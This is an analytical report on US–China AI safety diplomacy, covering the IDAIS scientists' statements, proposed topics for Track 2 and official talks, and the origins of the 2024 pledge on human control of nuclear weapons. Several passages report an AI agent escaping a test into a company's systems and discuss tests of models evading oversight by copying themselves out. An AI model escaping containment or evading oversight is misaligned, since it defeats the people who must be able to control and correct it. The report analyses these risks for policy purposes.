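Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which advises on policy and helps set standards. CAICT also promotes the safety pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. A revised version, released the day after the dialogue ended, added commitments to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in international discussions of AI safety. Five more companies joined. But the new text does not define the frontier risks and dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, was missing. It also found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the separate commitments AI developers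 made at an international summit in Seoul.

The closest match to the scientists' proposals is a framework for managing severe AI risks, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers that include cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory tested 18 models against them. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, and it co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue. The laboratory and the dialogues may have influenced each other. At the 2024 World AI Conference, two months before the Venice meeting, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed "yellow lines" as warnings before red lines. Western companies were already using similar thresholds, and the Venice signatories said they were building on those.

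China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared at an AI summit in France in February 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit leading Chinese experts with creating it. An official confirmed in July that the government had supported its founding. Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Hinton and Bengio had all just signed the Shanghai statement when they took part in CnAISDA's session at the World AI Conference that month. The Venice signatories had urged states to fund such institutes, so the dialogues may have helped bring CnAISDA about. But Beijing would have wanted a counterpart anyway once other governments had institutes that met one another.

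Official Chinese texts contain similar ideas, but it is hard to establish where they came from. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models that used more than a certain amount of computing power. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a Chinese standards framework now has a special tier for systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations. South Korea uses about the same figure, so China may simply have followed international practice. Like the Venice proposals, an action plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference includes emergency response and mutually recognised safety tests, but it names no body to carry them out.

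Chinese interest in the subject is also older than IDAIS. MIRI, an American institute that wants international limits on AI, collected official Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which traces China's willingness to cooperate back to at least 2017. The collection includes a July 2026 warning from Xi about loss of control, though a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by "loss of control" as AI safety researchers do.

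### Who signs and who stays away

One objection is that the organisers invite people who already worry about extreme risks, so the participants' agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The Shanghai list supports this objection, since at least seven of its 32 signatories led or worked for AI safety groups, including three who worked for the Safe AI Forum itself.

Few company leaders have signed the scientists' statements, especially from the United States. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, but no employee of an American AI company did. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek signed any of the first four statements. The rules the scientists agreed on would require these companies to register their models, pay for the audits and delay their releases,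 but people from the companies were mostly absent.

Defenders can reply that the companies have a financial interest in playing down the risks, and that the scientists are more credible because they are independent of the companies. Companies have also come to share some of the concern. Crellin reports that in August 2026 more than 100 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more widespread within months. The scientists had written something similar in London in April. But the companies called for stronger cyber defences, which many of them sell and which are much easier for them to support than a legal duty to delay a model.

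The reply is convincing about the danger of cyberattacks, because people with opposite interests now describe it in similar terms. It is less convincing about loss of control and the proposed remedies. The 400 researchers who wrote in October outnumber the participants at any IDAIS meeting, but they are also self-selected, since they chose to sign.

### Nuclear weapons and armed forces

The statements have little to do with the nuclear balance. The Beijing signatories recalled how scientists and governments had helped prevent nuclear war, and they wanted to stop AI from helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The London signatories listed "national security systems" among the possible targets of cyberattacks. But the Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not cover AI in nuclear command and control, or how armed forces should use AI in a crisis. In Venice, the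 scientists asked states to keep AI safety separate from wider strategic competition. This request is consistent with the advice of Guest and colleagues to avoid military subjects.

Taken literally, some of the red lines would still restrict armed forces. The ban on AI systems that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own has no exception for the Pentagon or the PLA, both of which could want such a system. But the scientists designed the enforcement with companies in mind. Losing access to foreign markets would hurt a developer that sells its models abroad, but not a military unit that builds a cyberweapon for its own use.

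## Which subjects can the two sides usefully discuss?

The scientists in IDAIS chose their subjects by how dangerous they thought AI could become. But a serious danger can be a poor subject for a dialogue between rivals if only one side worries about it, if a dispute over chips or Taiwan would take over the discussion, or if discussing it properly would teach the other side something harmful. Several researchers have tried to identify subjects that avoid these problems.

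### Common ground on paper

In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement between the two countries in existing documents. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American), including government policies and companies' own rules. They read them in the original languages and checked them against a list of AI risks and ways of governing AI, adapted from an archive of AI policies called AGORA. They graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

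One comparison of US and Chinese documents found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Documents from both countries express concern about unreliable AI systems and algorithms whose workings are hidden. They also support consulting many different groups about AI and using AI to improve safety. Most of this overlap concerns everyday AI failures rather than catastrophes. For example, a diagnostic system that misreads unusual scans would be a problem for hospitals in both countries, and either government can acknowledge this without conceding anything.

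Overlap between the two countries' public documents is a weak guide to what their experts can usefully discuss. Governments publish little about their most secret work, so a comparison of public texts tends to understate their interest in subjects such as AI in nuclear command. The two sides may also use the same words for different aims. When Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could have meant protecting users or, as Kimmel points out, protecting Chinese technology against foreign threats. If both countries already agree that AI should be reliable, their experts might learn more from discussing a subject on which they differ.

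The American set is also small. Three documents make up 21 per cent of it, compared with 10 per cent of the Chinese set, so a few texts that mention a risk can change the American result a good deal. All the documents in both sets predate the official talks in Geneva, the human control pledge and Trump's return to office.

The same eight researchers had already published a policy report with a nearly identical title, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). It set aside subjects that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing tensions, and matched others to different kinds of meeting. The researchers wanted governments to discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from non-state actors. Standards bodies could take up technical standards for reliability and robustness, and industry groups could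 talk to Chinese companies about ways to show where content came from. The researchers suggested that Track 2 dialogues discuss new approaches to safety, presumably because governments have not yet fixed their positions on these. Deciding which subjects suit which meetings is a political judgement that can't be made by comparing documents.

### Thirteen people's ratings

In a survey published in September 2026, Kimmel questioned seven former American officials who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. They rated twelve topics, some of them from the policy report by Siddiqui and colleagues, from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. "Feasibility" meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress on a topic, given the many ways in which US–China talks fail. "Value" meant the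 topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former officials and the participants in unofficial dialogues both thought that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely available code that companies and agencies in both countries depend on. The dialogue participants rated almost every topic as more feasible and more urgent than the former officials did.

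The former officials had reasons to be pessimistic. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 Washington and Beijing promised not to hack for trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. The agreement did not last, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the PLA did not connect the call. People who remember such episodes may give every topic a lower score. But the survey asked about government talks, which the former officials had conducted, so their scores are probably the better guide to what governments can manage soon. The other group may know more about which technical exchanges would be worthwhile.

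When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- AI models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives
- Biosecurity controls on models
- Risks specific to non-state actors
- Renewed discussion of nuclear risk

The first three are nearly one subject, since a cult that used a chatbot to design a pathogen would fall under all of them. Kimmel says they scored high because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. Open-source software is not on the list, so it must have scored lower on value or with the participants in unofficial dialogues.

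Thirteen people are too few for a precise ranking of the topics. If one of the seven former officials changed a score from 2 to 5, the group's average would rise by about 0.4 points, which could easily move a topic past the halfway mark. Kimmel found the officials through his professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so both groups may be keener on dialogue than their colleagues. All the officials were American, but feasibility depends just as much on Beijing. The gap between the two groups is more believable than the order of the topics, because it appeared on nearly every topic.

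Experts' views on feasibility can also go out of date quickly. In January 2024, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University doubted that the major AI powers could soon agree on arms control for AI in strategic decision-making. They expected more from cooperation against crime and terrorism, according to CSIS's translation of their essay, *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Biden and Xi made their pledge on nuclear weapons ten months later. It was a statement of principle rather than an arms control agreement, so Wang and Zhu were partly right, but they would hardly have expected an early success on nuclear weapons.

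### What experts can say without helping a rival

Guest and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in May 2024, asked which subjects Track 2 participants could discuss without leaking sensitive information. They considered two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" spreads knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both harmless and harmful) abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" reveals to a rival how capable a country's AI systems already are, against the wishes of that country's government.

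Participants can disclose sensitive information indirectly, through a passing remark or the topics they emphasize. If an engineer mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular danger, listeners may infer that the models are close to posing it. Similarly, if the Americans spend most of a meeting on AI-enabled cyberattacks, the Chinese might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models have recently become better at carrying them out.

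The two sides can safely discuss how much access independent auditors need to a company's model. One participant might argue that auditors must examine the model's inner workings, and another that they can learn enough by questioning it. Neither has to describe an unreleased model to make the case. The discussion would not help anyone build a more dangerous system, and it would not reveal what AI systems either country has unless someone illustrated a point with unpublished results.

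It would be unsafe for the two sides to discuss in detail how to test whether a model can help design a biological weapon. Testers need to know the most a model can do, so they try to draw out its best performance with carefully worded prompts or additional training. A good description of the test is therefore partly a set of instructions for getting the dangerous help. The discussion could also reveal how capable a side's models are, because some methods are relevant only to models above a certain level, and anyone who offers them implies having such a model.

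Guest and Williams are more willing to share tests of whether a model can evade human oversight, for example by copying itself to an outside server. They reason that a rival could hardly turn this ability directly into a weapon against the country that shared the test, but they admit that the same methods might help developers build better AI agents for any purpose. This concern is more serious after the incidents of 2026. In one of them, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that can do this already has some of the skills of an attacker, so tests of evasion are harder to separate from tests of offensive ability than they were in 2024.

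Some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make the model more useful. Guest and Williams therefore prefer methods that add little to a model's usefulness, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact. They are wary of sharing filters against misuse, because Beijing's idea of misuse includes political content, and Chinese developers could adapt a filter for questions about pathogens to block political questions.

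In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Where an exchange looks too risky, he would have the two sides discuss general approaches to testing instead. Weighing safety gains against capability gains is a sensible rule of thumb, but the percentages are only illustrative, and delegations have no agreed measure of safety.

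A later and wider study makes cooperation on evaluations look even harder. For *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered four dangers of joint research: it might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They judged that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on evaluations or computing infrastructure. For instance, a method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model should not make any model more capable.

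Verification still carries risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a government that helped design a checking device could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws. They also cite a hopeful precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI safety method is often part of how developers train the system, so it may be much harder to explain the method without revealing the training.

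Scott Singer of Carnegie, another of the study's contributors, would nevertheless begin official talks with testing for extreme risks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he proposes that the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. He would bar them from sharing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or the specialist biology they feed into models. He also wants American officials to work closely with AI companies, which know best which details would reveal secrets. His proposal is consistent with the study if the talks cover how to run tests but not their contents. Chinese institutions also have less to learn than they once did, since Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to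 his own company's.

Guest and Williams deliberately left open how much safety is worth giving up to avoid a leak, and they did not cover espionage against people who attend the meetings. Silence is also risky, because security agencies tend to assume the worst about a rival, and a country may then race against an opponent it overestimates. It is unclear from the race models that Guest and Williams cite whether more disclosure would help. In one model, disclosure makes a race more dangerous, but in a later one it does so only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

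### The Tsinghua agenda

Most of these proposals came from people at Western institutions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS complained about this in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), published three weeks before the September summit. She wrote that Beijing had asked for substantive technical talks but had not publicly set out an agenda, which left Americans to shape much of it. She proposed basing the agenda on the International AI Safety Report, which sorts the risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

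Xiao would begin with misuse by non-state actors, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons. The governments could identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also make their labels for AI-generated content compatible and work together against fraud. The negative lists fit oddly under non-state misuse, because criminals would ignore them and they would mainly restrain the two governments. The governments may therefore find them much harder to agree on than the word "misuse" suggests.

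She lists evaluation methods, pre-release testing and incident reporting as topics under malfunction that a joint technical working group could discuss at regular meetings. She points out that an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that escaped. Researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet than before, so she also wants online or third-country venues where they can disagree without risking their ability to travel or harm to their institutions.

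Systemic risks are the effects of AI on society as a whole, such as harm to children and the loss of jobs. Xiao considers these perhaps the least sensitive politically, and so the easiest place for the governments to show goodwill. She is probably right, but each country can protect its own children and retrain its own workers without the other's help. Talks limited to these subjects could go smoothly for years without reducing any of the dangers that cross borders.

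Xiao also proposes that relevant agencies name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller system for handling crises. She prefers to start small because neither government has much expertise in AI safety yet. Most of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for companies and universities, while officials have the authority to act in a crisis.

Xiao's agenda leaves less room for military AI than an earlier one from the same centre. Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI*, proposed discussing "technological safety", which covered flaws in the systems themselves, such as bias and loss of control, and "application security", which covered misuse, social change and the militarisation of AI. They worried that official talks would stall on American sanctions before reaching these subjects, and suggested that the governments authorise Track 2 meetings beforehand to clarify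 their aims. Xiao considers the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse more political than technical, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging safety incident reports and methods for testing models, as long as the exchange is mutual, according to AI Safety in China. She said China would not take part in a review system defined by Washington alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. American officials who want Beijing to limit the release of powerful open models may meet this objection early.

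### Nuclear, biological, cyber and loss of control

These sources measure different things. Guest and Williams judged how safe a subject is to discuss, Kimmel's respondents judged progress and importance, and the Chinese scholars proposed agendas. The table shows where each source places the four risks.

| Source | Nuclear | Biological | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhu, January 2024 | Agreement on arms control unlikely soon | Not a separate topic | Not a separate topic | Human extinction by AI partly science fiction |
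| Guest and Williams, May 2024 | Not ranked | Detailed tests risky to share | Detailed tests risky to share | Tests of evasion safer to share |
| Kimmel's survey, September 2026 | In the leading four, and above 50 per cent feasibility among former officials | In the leading four | Fixing open-source software above 50 per cent among former officials, but outside the leading four | Outside the leading four |
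| Xiao, September 2026 | Not a separate topic | Among the first topics | Among the first topics | Comes under malfunction, after misuse |
| Cai, May 2026 | Red lines for AI in nuclear command | Not a separate topic | High-risk issue | High-risk issue |

Biological misuse comes closest to being an agreed priority among the proposals from 2026, but the details of testing for it, such as how to get a pathogen design out of a chatbot, are among the riskiest things to share. The two sides can avoid sharing those details by concentrating on barriers outside the AI model. They could compare how they screen orders for dangerous DNA, or how they secure laboratories, which Singer says countries will need to do worldwide.

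The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because many of these people know and use each other's work. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and helped lead the study of technical cooperation. Guest and Williams thank him for his input, and Kimmel borrowed some of his topics. The similar priority of Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, counts for more because he reached it from outside this circle. Semafor reported in May 2026 that he wanted talks on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors".

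Cyber risks also rank high among possible subjects. After seven years of Track 2 meetings, David Edelman and Ryan Hass described them to Brookings as a shared concern, along with biological risks. But both governments have cyber forces, which makes it harder to share information. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in software that runs hospitals in both countries. If Washington tells Beijing before a fix is ready, it gives Beijing a possible weapon. If it waits until the fix is public, it tells Beijing little beyond what is already published. A rule to inform the software's maintainers first might avoid the problem. Trust is already low, since a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

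Loss of control has moved up the Chinese list since Wang and Zhu wrote. By May 2026, Sun Chenghao was also proposing that the two countries assess the risk of losing control over AI agents. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further, urging the governments to discuss the speed of AI development itself as a way to keep humans in control. This is a much harder subject than tests or incident reports, because each country would have to consider slowing down in a race it hopes to win. Kimmel expects Beijing to suspect that such proposals are a covert way to contain its rise. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) describes the official dialogue's remit as covering AI's risks and benefits in general, so the dialogue could in principle take up any of these subjects.

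The sources differ most on nuclear risk, partly because the term covers two subjects. One is terrorists using AI to help build a bomb, which threatens both countries and so belongs with biological misuse. The other is the use of AI in the two countries' own nuclear forces, where they are rivals. The former officials still rated nuclear risk as a feasible subject, and Kimmel connects their score with the existing pledge. Sun would build on the pledge by adding detailed methods for assessing risk and inviting Britain, France and Russia to join. Xiao leaves nuclear weapons off her list, although she warns that malfunctions could be misread.

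## Did unofficial talks lead to the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had published a very similar sentence seven months earlier. Of the official US–China steps on AI, this pledge is the most likely to have come out of an unofficial dialogue, and enough is public about how the governments reached it to test whether it did.

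### From Woodside to Geneva

Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, a year before the agreement, some Chinese media reported that the presidents would declare their support for human oversight of nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) also thought this a likely point of agreement. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, expected any deal to be "low-hanging fruit". The presidents made no such declaration and agreed only that experts from the two governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

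Those experts met once, for seven hours at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with about nine officials on each side, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, who included officials from the Commerce Department. The Chinese account, translated by the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, led by Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

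US officials publicly set low expectations before the Geneva talks. They planned an exchange of views without "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also ruled out technical collaboration and any bargaining over American technology restrictions. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reports that a senior official would not say whether nuclear weapons were a priority.

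At the meeting, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House statement (2024), and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Both governments said that AI brings opportunities and risks, but their accounts of the meeting otherwise have little in common.

Four people who attended the meeting remember it as a disappointment. They told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". Ryan Hass of Brookings called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor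 preparation, which had left the two sides expecting different agendas and results.

The choice of delegates made this worse. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. They also write that the meeting focused on military AI, which is hard to believe because no defence officials were listed as attending. Nuclear weapons did come up, though, and according to The Japan Times, both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war.

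It is unclear how directly the Geneva meeting led to the pledge. AI Safety in China writes that the meeting "produced" the agreement later that year. Sullivan, who oversaw the American negotiations, recalls no significant results from Geneva but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Kimmel says in ChinaTalk that the governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. Neither government's account of the Geneva or Lima meetings mentions such a group. If it existed, it would be the most direct official link between the Geneva meeting and the pledge.

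### What the presidents affirmed in Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Pacific countries. According to the White House readout (2024), they agreed that humans must keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also committed to developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

China published two accounts of the meeting. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), the foreign ministry spokesperson's summary, includes the sentences on nuclear weapons and military AI in almost the same words as the American readout. The main Chinese readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints beside the American one, includes the nuclear sentence but omits the one on military AI. Beijing was evidently comfortable giving the nuclear pledge more prominence than the general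 promise about military AI.

The presidents signed no joint document, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) notes that their pledge is not binding. The pledge does not define "human control" or mention AI, although the sentences around it do mention AI.

The 2024 agreement is also narrower than many descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system wrongly concludes from satellite data that 20 missiles are on their way and recommends a response. The president has six minutes, too little time to check the data, and approves the recommendation. Both governments could still say that they kept the pledge, because a human made the decision.

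The sentence also doesn't prohibit AI from carrying out steps after the decision to use nuclear weapons, such as choosing a route for a nuclear-armed drone or passing launch orders to submarines. It is unclear whether a leader could decide in advance by ordering a machine to retaliate automatically if an attack destroys the capital, since a human would have chosen the policy but would not make the decision to launch at the time.

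Neither government can check that the other is complying. Even an inspector with full access to the software and written procedures could not be sure that officers would follow the procedures in a crisis. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), Sullivan later compared the problem with older arms control. Missiles and warheads can be counted from their detectable signatures, he argued, but it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do.

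At the White House briefing in Lima (2024), Sullivan made only a modest case for the pledge. He did not believe either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI. He worried more about the long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field, and said that "you need to start somewhere".

### Four tests of influence

If a dialogue shaped the pledge, its participants should have discussed the idea before the governments did and had access to people who could act on it. The official wording should also resemble theirs, and the officials involved should give them some credit. A dialogue could meet the first three expectations without having had any influence, because well-connected experts tend to discuss what governments are already considering.

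Brookings published the teams' shared understanding on 5 April 2024, before the Geneva and Lima meetings but after US officials had taken up the idea. The Deccan Herald reported that Sullivan announced in June 2023 that Washington would seek a global accord to stop AI programs from authorising nuclear use without a human in the decision loop. Sullivan also writes that the pledge took more than a year to negotiate, so officials must have been working on it by the autumn of 2023.

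The teams had been meeting since 2019 and may have reached their understanding well before they published it. No public document gives the date. They can therefore show that Chinese experts accepted the principle at least seven months before Xi affirmed it, but not that the teams thought of it before American officials did.

Participants had access to government in both capitals. The two institutes sent summaries to government departments, and Fu Ying had been a vice foreign minister. Brookings wrote that the teams had worked discreetly in part to help the governments become confident enough to discuss these questions directly.

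Nobody has shown that the people who negotiated the pledge received or read a summary. Two days after the Lima meeting, Sun and Zhang suggested that governments authorise Track 2 talks to prepare for official ones. Sun, whose centre co-hosts the dialogue, would have had less reason to suggest this if the governments had already been using the dialogue that way.

The wording from the unofficial talks matches the 2024 pledge quite closely, but other texts also resemble the pledge. In July 2022, for example, the United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

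| Text | What humans must control | Covers warning and advice before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if critical |
| Sullivan's proposal, June 2023 | Any authorisation to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Brookings–Tsinghua understanding, April 2024 | The final decision to use nuclear weapons, for which humans must also be responsible | No |
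| Biden–Xi pledge, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

The Lima wording is closer to the experts' version than to the allies' 2022 commitment, which also covered the steps that inform and carry out a decision. This similarity is the best textual evidence that the dialogue influenced the agreement. But Sullivan's 2023 proposal was just as narrow, and negotiators who could not agree on the allies' longer text might have cut it down to the same few words. The agreement also left out the most distinctive part of the experts' version, the requirement that humans be responsible for the decision.

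No official has publicly credited the dialogue with the pledge. Sullivan discusses both the pledge and Track 2 in his 2026 essay, but he describes the pledge as the product of official negotiation. He calls unofficial talks "valuable" and wants them to continue, but writes that nothing can substitute for direct contact between governments. When Hass asked David Edelman in 2026 how he would answer people who doubt the value of Track 2, Edelman did not mention the pledge, although helping to produce it would have been their dialogue's most impressive achievement.

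This silence is not conclusive. Former officials like to take credit for their own diplomacy, participants in a dialogue that offers governments deniability may feel obliged to keep quiet, and Chinese officials have said very little about why Beijing agreed. Still, the dialogue has not passed the fourth test, which was the most likely to distinguish a dialogue that had influence from one that only discussed the same subject.

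### What else could explain the pledge

The United States had already made this commitment on its own in 2022, so the question is why China agreed in November 2024 after declining to do so at Woodside. When a reporter asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

American officials had pressed Beijing repeatedly in the meantime. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, noted that a State Department official publicly urged China in May 2024 to match the American commitment. Asia Financial described this as a request for China to declare that AI would never control its nuclear arms. Sullivan's account of a negotiation lasting more than a year suggests that officials also pursued the matter in private. This pressure explains how the proposal reached Chinese leaders without help from unofficial talks.

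Beijing may also have agreed because it gave up little by making the pledge. Paul Scharre, an American specialist in military AI, called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" in Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country already thought the restraint was in its own interest and would have kept to it whatever the other did. In their view, the governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. Lonergan also cites a 2021 paper in which Beijing acknowledged that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation.

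Sullivan disagrees that the pledge was easy to get. He writes that Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Agreeing with the United States would therefore separate China from Russia on a nuclear question. Sullivan negotiated the pledge and has an interest in making it sound difficult, but the timing supports him, since the presidents could have made the pledge at Woodside if it had no drawbacks for China.

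Beijing also declined to endorse a document on military AI at an international summit in Seoul in September 2024, two months before Lima. That document repeated the broader 2022 language about informing and executing nuclear decisions. China may have objected to those extra words, to other parts of the document, or to signing an American-backed text alongside many other countries. The first explanation fits best with Beijing's later acceptance of the Lima wording, which left out the extra words. Whatever the reason, the refusal makes it less likely that the experts' understanding, public since April, had settled the question for Chinese leaders.

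The American election probably best explains the timing. Biden wanted to secure what he had gained with Xi before Donald Trump took office, according to WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. The Chinese account of the meeting calls for a smooth transition between administrations, and Xi said he was ready to work with the next one. A short sentence on human control gave both leaders a result to announce while trade, chips and Taiwan remained in dispute. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear talks, which Beijing had suspended that July. The Lowy Institute connects the pledge with Russian nuclear threats, which may have given Beijing another reason to appear responsible, though Russia had been making them for more than two years.

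Together, these explanations can account for the pledge without any unofficial dialogue. The strongest argument that the dialogue mattered is that it made Beijing's decision easier. Chinese experts with government connections had already worked through the idea with Americans and found wording they could accept, so they could have assured officials that it was safe to agree to. This would resemble the Pugwash scientists' role in the ABM Treaty, except that in this case no witness has described Chinese experts or officials changing their minds.

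The evidence therefore supports at most a small contribution from unofficial talks, and is also consistent with none. A dated summary sent to a Chinese ministry, or an account by one of Beijing's negotiators, could change that judgement. The agreement's influence on unofficial experts is easier to document. After Lima, Tsinghua CISS published a proposal to extend the pledge to more nuclear powers and to other strategic weapons, with Track 2 dialogues working out which weapons to include.

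### Why Geneva had no successor until 2026

The governments intended to meet again. Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, agreed in Beijing in August 2024 to continue cooperating on AI, as Lim reported in *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* (2024). Geopolitechs reported an agreement to hold a second round of the dialogue, but that round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025.

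The first meeting had given neither side much reason to hurry. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington wanted a specialised channel for AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Sun and Zhang add that continuing American restrictions on technology had made China much less willing to cooperate. Washington considered these restrictions separate and non-negotiable, but Beijing took them as evidence of the Americans' real aims.

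The two governments also disagreed about how soon they needed to act. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang sincerely supported talks but expected them to develop slowly. Chinese officials were less convinced than the Americans that companies would soon build AI systems that nobody could control, and focused more on using AI across the economy. Daniel Remler, a State Department official who attended the Geneva talks, doubts that Chinese officials were as uninterested in the most advanced systems as they claimed. He attributes China's lag behind the United States to a shortage of computing power rather than choice.

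After January 2025, the main obstacle was in Washington. Sullivan says he advised Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but that it showed little interest and favoured a hands-off approach to AI. He served the previous president and is not a neutral witness, but Geopolitechs also describes the new administration as lukewarm and more concerned with chip exports. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the AI race would take everything.

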